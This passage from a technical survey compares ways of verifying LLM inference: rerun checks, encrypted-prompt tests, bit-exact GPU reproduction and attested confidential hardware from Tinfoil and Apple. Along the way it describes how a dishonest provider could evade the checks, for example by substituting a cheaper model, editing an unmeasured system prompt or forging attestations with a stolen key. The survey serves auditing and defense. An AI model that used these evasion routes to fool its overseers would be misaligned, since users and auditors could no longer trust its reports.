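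The check wrongly rejected 3.5% of honest runs on average and accepted fewer than 3% of runs of smaller models. A provider could cheat a simple version by constructing a 4 KB record without running any model, which worked 99.9% of the time. The full version therefore adds a secret from the platform. Ong and colleagues object that a provider might obtain such a secret by signing up as a customer. The check also covers only the processing of the prompt, so a provider could run the large model on the prompt and generate the reply with a small one.

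*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) spreads inference over a network of computers that all hold the model's weights. One machine generates the reply and commits to its hidden states with a signed hash tree. Others repeat the computation as a prefill, and a program on a blockchain compares randomly chosen values. Operators can't tell whether a job is a customer's request or a check, so cheating on either is risky. The scheme requires most verifiers across the whole network to be honest, and verifiers have to see the full text of any reply they check.

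Wang and colleagues estimate that a check takes about 1% of the compute used for the original inference. They divide the length of the prompt by the combined length of the prompt and reply, which gives 1% for a 100-token prompt with a 9,900-token reply. For the shop, with perhaps 400 tokens of input and a 20-token reply, the result is 95%. Rerunning takes little compute compared with a cryptographic proof, but 1% isn't typical for short replies to long prompts.

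*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) builds on methods that let a provider run a model on encrypted text. The customer hides three extra tokens at random places in the prompt and blocks attention between them and the real text. A trusted party has already computed the correct logits for many such triples. The provider can't tell which tokens are the test, so it has to process them all properly. The customer then compares the logits for the three hidden tokens with the stored ones. In the paper's experiments, honest runs differed from the stored logits by at most 11 units in total, while a model with one extra training step differed by at least 471.

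A provider could still skip one token at random. With 100 real tokens and three test tokens, this would go undetected 97% of the time. A second protocol therefore adds one of 100 secret noise patterns to the real tokens, and the customer checks that the pattern is still recognizable in the output. A provider that skips a token then passes at most 1% of the time. But recognition is only about 99% accurate per token. If every token had to match and errors were independent, an honest run over 100 tokens would fail 63% of the time, so the protocol needs a more tolerant rule or a better detector.

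This protocol took 22 seconds to produce one token with Llama-2-7B, compared with 370 seconds for the proof system zkLLM. It is faster because it splits the computation between parties who must not collude. If the provider samples the tokens, the protocol doesn't verify the sampling at temperatures above 0.

### Why honest runs differ

Most of these checks must allow for rounding differences between honest runs. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which Qwen3-235B answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different replies. Lim and Yong repeatedly ran the same model on the same input on a GPU, and four of 20 repetitions differed from the first run.

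The type of GPU matters as well. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with four multiplications:

65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

The correct answer is 0.002. An Nvidia A100 returns 0.0020, but an L40S returns 0 because it rounds away both small numbers when adding them to the large ones. Checks must tolerate such differences, and Badash and colleagues warn that a provider could deliberately hide harmful changes within that tolerance. *EigenAI* (2026) proposes avoiding the differences by allowing only one type of GPU.

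### Reproducing the rounding exactly

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of this variation isn't random. Each result follows from the order in which the GPU adds numbers, and that order follows from facts that the provider could record:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the format the server uses
- how the server divides the model among GPUs
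- the versions of the software
- the number of requests in each batch

When Cankaya kept these the same, repeated runs agreed in every bit, except with a few programs for compressed weights that add partial results in whatever order they finish. The number of other requests in a batch could change a result, but the content of those requests never did.

Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, then wrote software that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the GPU's rounding, so the verifier doesn't need the same GPU. An A100, for example, adds eight products to a running total in one step and cuts off any bits that don't fit in a 26-bit window. The software makes the same cuts in the same order. It uses tables for functions such as exponentials, which GPUs approximate in their own way.

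The main tests used Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The software matched every intermediate value in the feed-forward part of a layer on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. For the attention part, it matched all 71 million values at a length of 4,000 tokens. Badash and colleagues independently reproduced large matrix multiplications from three generations of Nvidia GPUs without error, but they did not reproduce a whole model.

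The software doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the largest ones, or chips from makers other than Nvidia. On H100-generation chips, Nvidia's library sometimes uses undocumented programs for sequences shorter than about 250 tokens. Software imitation is also slow, so Cankaya suggests checking a random sample. An auditor who checked 3,200 sequences would have a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports one in 1,000.

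Cankaya does not cover sampling. With exact logits, an agreed seed and a fixed sampling rule, only one token would be valid at each step, and a provider could no longer hide small changes within the tolerance. When two tokens are almost tied, it might still be able to try several batch sizes and keep the result it prefers.

### What the verifier needs

The methods need different things from the verifier.

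| Method | What the check binds | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | model and input, for a given reply | weights and full text |
| Token-DiFR | model, input and choice of tokens | weights, full text, seed and sampling program |
| SVIP | processing of the prompt | prompt, a secret and a small network from the platform |
| VeriLLM | hidden states of one run | weights and full text, held by many independent machines |
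| Encrypted prompts | model and, with noise, the processing of every prompt token | full prompt and stored logits from a trusted party |

Not every check requires the verifier to have the weights, the full text and the seed. A customer using SVIP or encrypted prompts doesn't need the weights, and a check at temperature 0 doesn't need the seed. But someone other than the provider must already have run the model to train SVIP's networks or compute the stored logits, and only the provider can run a closed model. The customer also doesn't have access to any hidden system prompt, and often doesn't have the seed.

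Such a customer can still study the replies. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models by asking trivial questions and comparing how often each one-token answer appears. This could reveal that a provider has replaced its model, but not which model produced a particular reply. A single reply provides much weaker evidence. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish Llama-2-13B's replies from those of six smaller models, it rejected 36% of the genuine replies and accepted 59% of the smaller models' replies.

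### An appointed auditor

A provider could instead give the weights, hidden prompts and seeds to an auditor that its customers trust. The auditor could then run Token-DiFR on closed models and catch errors in sampling, a step that many cryptographic proofs leave out. The auditor would need to confirm that its copy of the weights matches a published commitment.

The weights are among the most valuable things a developer owns, and a second copy gives thieves another place to steal them from. The auditor could work on a machine inside the provider's building, but would then have to trust that machine. Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the model and seed as private inputs to a proof, though proving takes more computation. A developer can also use rerun checks on its own servers without sharing the weights. This would help it find bugs and compromised machines but would not convince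 an outsider.

Privacy also limits the auditor, because checking the reply about store credit requires reading the shopper's conversation, the shop's instructions and the policy page. The auditor could send its own test questions instead, but these wouldn't show whether the provider altered a particular shopper's reply.

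## Trusted hardware and what it measures

An auditor who reruns a closed model needs a copy of the weights and has to read the conversations being audited. Trusted hardware can avoid both problems, because the machine that runs the model also produces the evidence. Some processors can run a confidential virtual machine, an isolated part of a server whose memory the processor encrypts so that the server's operator can't read or change it. The processor also signs an attestation of the software that started inside the virtual machine, and a customer can check this attestation without seeing the weights.

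*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) recommends this kind of hardware for catching providers that replace one model with another. It calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable". Statistical tests on replies need many queries and miss subtle substitutions, and tests that compare token probabilities fail because the probabilities vary from run to run even on honest servers. That verdict looks too broad, since Token-DiFR reliably caught 4-bit compression, though it can't help a customer who lacks the model's weights.

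### From start-up to a signed report

Tinfoil rents out open-weight models on such machines, and its documentation, *Backend infrastructure*, describes the process. The processor hashes the firmware, which runs first and prepares the machine. It then hashes the kernel (the core of the operating system) and a short line of settings that the kernel receives at start-up. Together these hashes form the measurement, so changing one byte of the firmware, the kernel or the settings changes the measurement.

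The processor puts the measurement in the attestation report, along with a public key that the software generated inside the sealed machine. The processor then signs the report with a key that the chip's maker has certified.

Before sending a prompt, the client's program checks that the signature leads back to the maker's root certificate, which is built into the program. It then compares the measurement with the value published for that software release. Tinfoil records these values in a public, append-only log. Finally, the program checks that its encrypted connection uses the public key in the report. Without this check, the provider could show a report from a genuine sealed machine and send the prompt to an ordinary server.

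The reply comes back over the same connection, so the client knows it came from the attested machine. But a court would have only the client's word for this, as with other records of an encrypted connection. Settling a dispute would also require the measured software to sign each reply.

### Adding the GPU

A large model also needs a GPU, and the operator can reach the connections that carry data to it. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for private inference, explains how a GPU joins the sealed machine. The operator switches the GPU into a confidential mode, the processor and GPU set up a secure session, and all data is encrypted on its way into the GPU's memory.

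The GPU produces its own attestation. In Tinfoil's service, the software in the sealed machine checks this attestation during start-up and shuts down if the check fails. The processor's measurement covers this software, so a client who verifies the processor's report also learns that the GPU passed. *OpenPcc* instead combines the evidence from both chips in one token, which a third party signs.

Large models often need several GPUs. Tinfoil warns that Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, doesn't encrypt data that passes directly between GPUs. Tinfoil's software won't start with multiple Hopper GPUs unless the measured configuration explicitly allows it. The newer Blackwell generation doesn't need this exception in the configurations Tinfoil supports.

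### What the measurement leaves out

Tinfoil (2026) points out in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* that "attestation measures launch state, not runtime state". The weights load from disk after the machine has started, so the processor's launch measurement doesn't include them. The measurement can still tie the attestation to specific weights if it covers both their expected hash and the code that checks the weights against it.

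Tinfoil splits the weights into 4 KB blocks and builds a hash tree over them. The root goes into a configuration file, and the hash of that file goes into the kernel's start-up settings, which the processor measures. Whenever the model server reads a block, the kernel checks it against the root and returns an error if it doesn't match. Loading the weights from a fast disk takes about 80% longer with these checks, but they don't slow inference afterwards.

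For a public model, Tinfoil ties the root to one version of the model on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Anyone can rebuild the root from that version. With private weights, customers can confirm only that the root hasn't changed.

A provider can bind the chat template, tokenizer, system prompt, default temperature and retrieval index in the same way, by including them in the measured image or by having measured code check their hashes against measured values. Measured code can also hash whatever it loads and report the result to the client, who must compare it with an expected value. If the provider uses none of these methods for an item, it can change that item and the attestation will still verify.

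An index that changes every day doesn't fit easily into a fixed image. Tinfoil lets developers attach an encrypted disk for changing data, but the disk isn't part of the measurement. According to its documentation, the encryption doesn't prevent someone from restoring an older copy. If the shop kept its policy pages there, the operator could restore last year's 45-day policy without being able to read it, and the attestation would still be valid.

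The measurement also doesn't show that the software works correctly. If Anthropic had attested its servers in August 2025, the measured software would have included the bug that picked wrong tokens, and every bad reply would have come from a machine with a valid attestation. The measurement also stays the same if an intruder exploits a flaw in the model server after start-up.

### The shop's prompt, inside and outside the image

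Suppose the shop runs its assistant in a sealed machine and puts the system prompt in the measured image. An employee then adds "Do not mention store credit" to the prompt and restarts the machine. The measurement no longer matches the published value, so the shopper's program does not send the question. The employee would have to publish a new release to get the change accepted, and anyone who inspected that release could read the added sentence.

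In a second version, the image contains a program that downloads the prompt from a settings store at start-up. The employee edits the prompt in the store and restarts the machine. The image hasn't changed, so the measurement stays the same.

| | Prompt in the image | Prompt from the settings store |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | measurement A, client accepts | measurement C, client accepts |
| Store credit sentence added | measurement B, client refuses | measurement C, client accepts |

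Both versions start with a valid attestation, but only the first binds the prompt. In the second, the attestation shows that the program will use whatever text the store contains.

Developers can build either version on Tinfoil. According to its guide to settings and secrets, ordinary values in the configuration file are measured. For a secret, such as a database password, the file lists only the name, and the value is stored elsewhere. A developer who stored the prompt as a secret could therefore change it without publishing a new release, presumably without affecting the measurement.

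Someone who reads the configuration could notice this, because it lists the secret's name. Tinfoil also blocks outbound connections unless the configuration permits them, so a program that downloads its prompt has to declare network access. A client that only compares hashes would miss both signs.

The shop could keep its prompt secret and still bind it by putting a salted hash of the text in the image. The measured program would accept a downloaded prompt only if it matched the hash. Like the hidden prompts in Song's design, this would prevent unannounced changes without revealing the prompt to the shopper.

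### Apple's and Tinfoil's services

In 2024, Apple announced a service that runs some of the models behind Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its devices. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that a user's device sends data only to servers whose measurements appear in a public log. All code that runs on a server must be part of the measured software, and the model files have the same protection against tampering as the code. The servers have no remote shell that staff could use to change them while they are running.

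Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if a relevant update is available. A device may therefore use software that outsiders haven't yet been able to inspect, although Apple can't later remove or replace the log entry unnoticed. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for running the published software on a Mac with demonstration models. Researchers can use these tools to study how the code handles a request, but they can learn little about the production model's answers from those of a demonstration model.

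The device sends the prompt, the choice of model and the inference settings with each request. The measurement doesn't cover them, but encryption prevents anyone outside the attested server from altering them on the way. Apple's security guide has an appendix on services that take settings at run time, according to a contents list on the website ConductAtlas. Anyone relying on the measurement to bind a particular setting would need to check that it isn't one of those supplied at run time.

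Tinfoil publishes more of what outsiders need to rebuild its software, and its documentation describes its machine image as reproducible byte for byte. *OpenPcc* surveyed six designs, not including Tinfoil, and found no complete service that an outsider could rebuild from source. It notes that people can inspect Apple's software images but can't reproduce them, because only part of the source code is public.

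| | Apple | Tinfoil |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | all code on the server | firmware, kernel and the hash of the configuration |
| Weights | same tamper protection as the code | checked against a root in the configuration |
| Published | measurements, software images, some source code | measurements, configuration, source code of security-critical parts |
| Set at run time | prompt, model choice, inference settings | requests, secrets, separate variables for each deployment, data on writable disks |

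Tinfoil also attests its router, whose code contains a fixed list that links each model name to one public code repository. Tinfoil can't link a name to a different repository without changing the router's measurement. The router checks each model server's attestation before using that server. This design addresses the problem of a router secretly sending difficult questions to a cheaper model.

However, the list doesn't specify a version. The router accepts the latest release from the repository, so Tinfoil could publish a new release with other weights or settings without changing the router's measurement. The router reports which release it is using for each model, and an evaluator who wants to connect test results with later replies has to record that release too.

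Token counts also come from attested software. The router sends them to Tinfoil's billing program, which is closed-source and runs outside the sealed machines. The attestation therefore supports the counts but not the final bill.

### Private prompts and known configurations

Companies mostly sell these services as a way to keep data private. In a white paper, Anthropic defines a confidential inference system as one that protects the confidentiality of users' data, the model, or both. *OpenPcc* compares designs by seven properties, including encryption, deletion of user data and anonymity. Remote attestation is also one of the seven, but its purpose there is to let users check a server before trusting it with a prompt.

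An attestation identifies the software a server runs, but someone still has to find out what that software does. A server could produce a valid attestation while keeping every conversation secret but running a heavily compressed model with instructions never to mention store credit, or while running exactly the advertised configuration but publishing every conversation. A shopper who hears that a service is "attested" needs to know which promise the company's reviewers checked.

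Privacy can help with verification in one way. In Solberg's system, a provider could withhold a reply because of its content and get a new random draw. An operator that sees only encrypted traffic can't do this, although the length of a reply might give it a hint about the content. The measured software could still withhold replies, but inspectors could find the code that does it.

### Speed and coverage

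Trusted hardware can cover almost the whole serving pipeline because it runs ordinary programs. The chat template, a search program, top-p sampling, stop strings and a second model that filters replies can all run on it without a mathematical description of each step. The model can use its usual floating-point arithmetic, so the provider doesn't need to make an integer version.

Recent measurements of the slowdown vary widely. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, compared an H100 with and without protection. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured how much longer users wait when requests arrive at a fixed rate. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested the newer B200. Tinfoil reports a test in which the think tank Pour Demain ran a model of about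 744 billion parameters on eight H200s, with extra software for examining the model's internal values.

| Test | Hardware | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4 to 8% lower throughput |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference* | H100 | about 21% higher latency for Mistral-7B, 27 to 30% for Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | B200 | about 1 to 3% lower throughput |
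| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | B200 | 30 to 40% |
| Pour Demain | eight H200s | 33 to 38%, with the extra software |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of service, so their lowest figure needs independent confirmation, but their explanation of the spread is useful. Protection adds a fixed delay each time the processor gives the GPU an instruction, and extra work when data passes between GPUs, but it doesn't slow the GPU's own calculations. A server that handles many requests together spreads the fixed delay over all of them. Chrapek and colleagues also found smaller penalties with larger batches and longer inputs, as did *EnclaveX* (2026) on an H200.

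Checking the attestation adds little overhead if the client or a gateway can reuse the result. In *OpenPcc*'s tests, the check added a few milliseconds per request. Even the largest overhead in the table is tiny compared with that of a cryptographic proof.

### Trusting the chip

Cai and colleagues write that this hardware can provide "provable cryptographic guarantees of model integrity" with modest overhead. The hashes and signatures are cryptographic, but they show only what the chip reported. The report is true if the chip measured the right software and nobody else could use its signing key, but no mathematical proof establishes either condition.

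The customer has to trust the chip's maker. Anyone who obtained the maker's root key could certify a fake chip that signed any report. A fault in the firmware could also let the operator change the contents of a sealed machine. The maker can release a fix, but clients have to reject reports from machines that still run the old version.

An attacker might also learn secrets through a side channel, such as the time a computation takes, its power use or its pattern of memory access. Someone with physical access could connect equipment to the server's memory or circuits. Apple assumed in its original design that a skilled attacker with access to a server might defeat some of its protections. Apple photographs the components in high resolution before sealing each server, fits a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks. It also hides the sender's identity from its load balancers,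 so an attacker who controls one server can't steer a chosen person's requests to it.

These precautions work better for privacy than for verification, because a provider that wants to deceive its customers owns the building and can work on the chips for months. One successful attack could also do much more damage to verification. Reading one server's memory exposes the conversations on that server, but a provider with a stolen signing key could run a cheap model on ordinary machines and sign reports that name the expensive one. It could continue until the chipmaker found out and revoked the key.

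Who makes the chip therefore matters. *OpenPcc* objects that Apple both runs its service and certifies the hardware, so users have no independent party to rely on. Tinfoil uses AMD or Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs, and none of those companies runs Tinfoil's service.

Apple has since extended its service to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (2026) describes servers with Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so stealing one vendor's key shouldn't be enough to defeat it. Apple also keeps a public-style, append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. Apple doesn't rely on the sealed machines alone to stop side-channel attacks, and it was still phasing in all the protections during a preview in summer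 2026.

All these arrangements depend on particular chips. A provider whose accelerators lack a confidential mode would have to replace them before it could offer this evidence for the model's computation. A provider that uses chips from several makers needs a separate chain of trust for each maker. Clients would also have to update their checks for each new generation of chips with different keys, firmware and known weaknesses.
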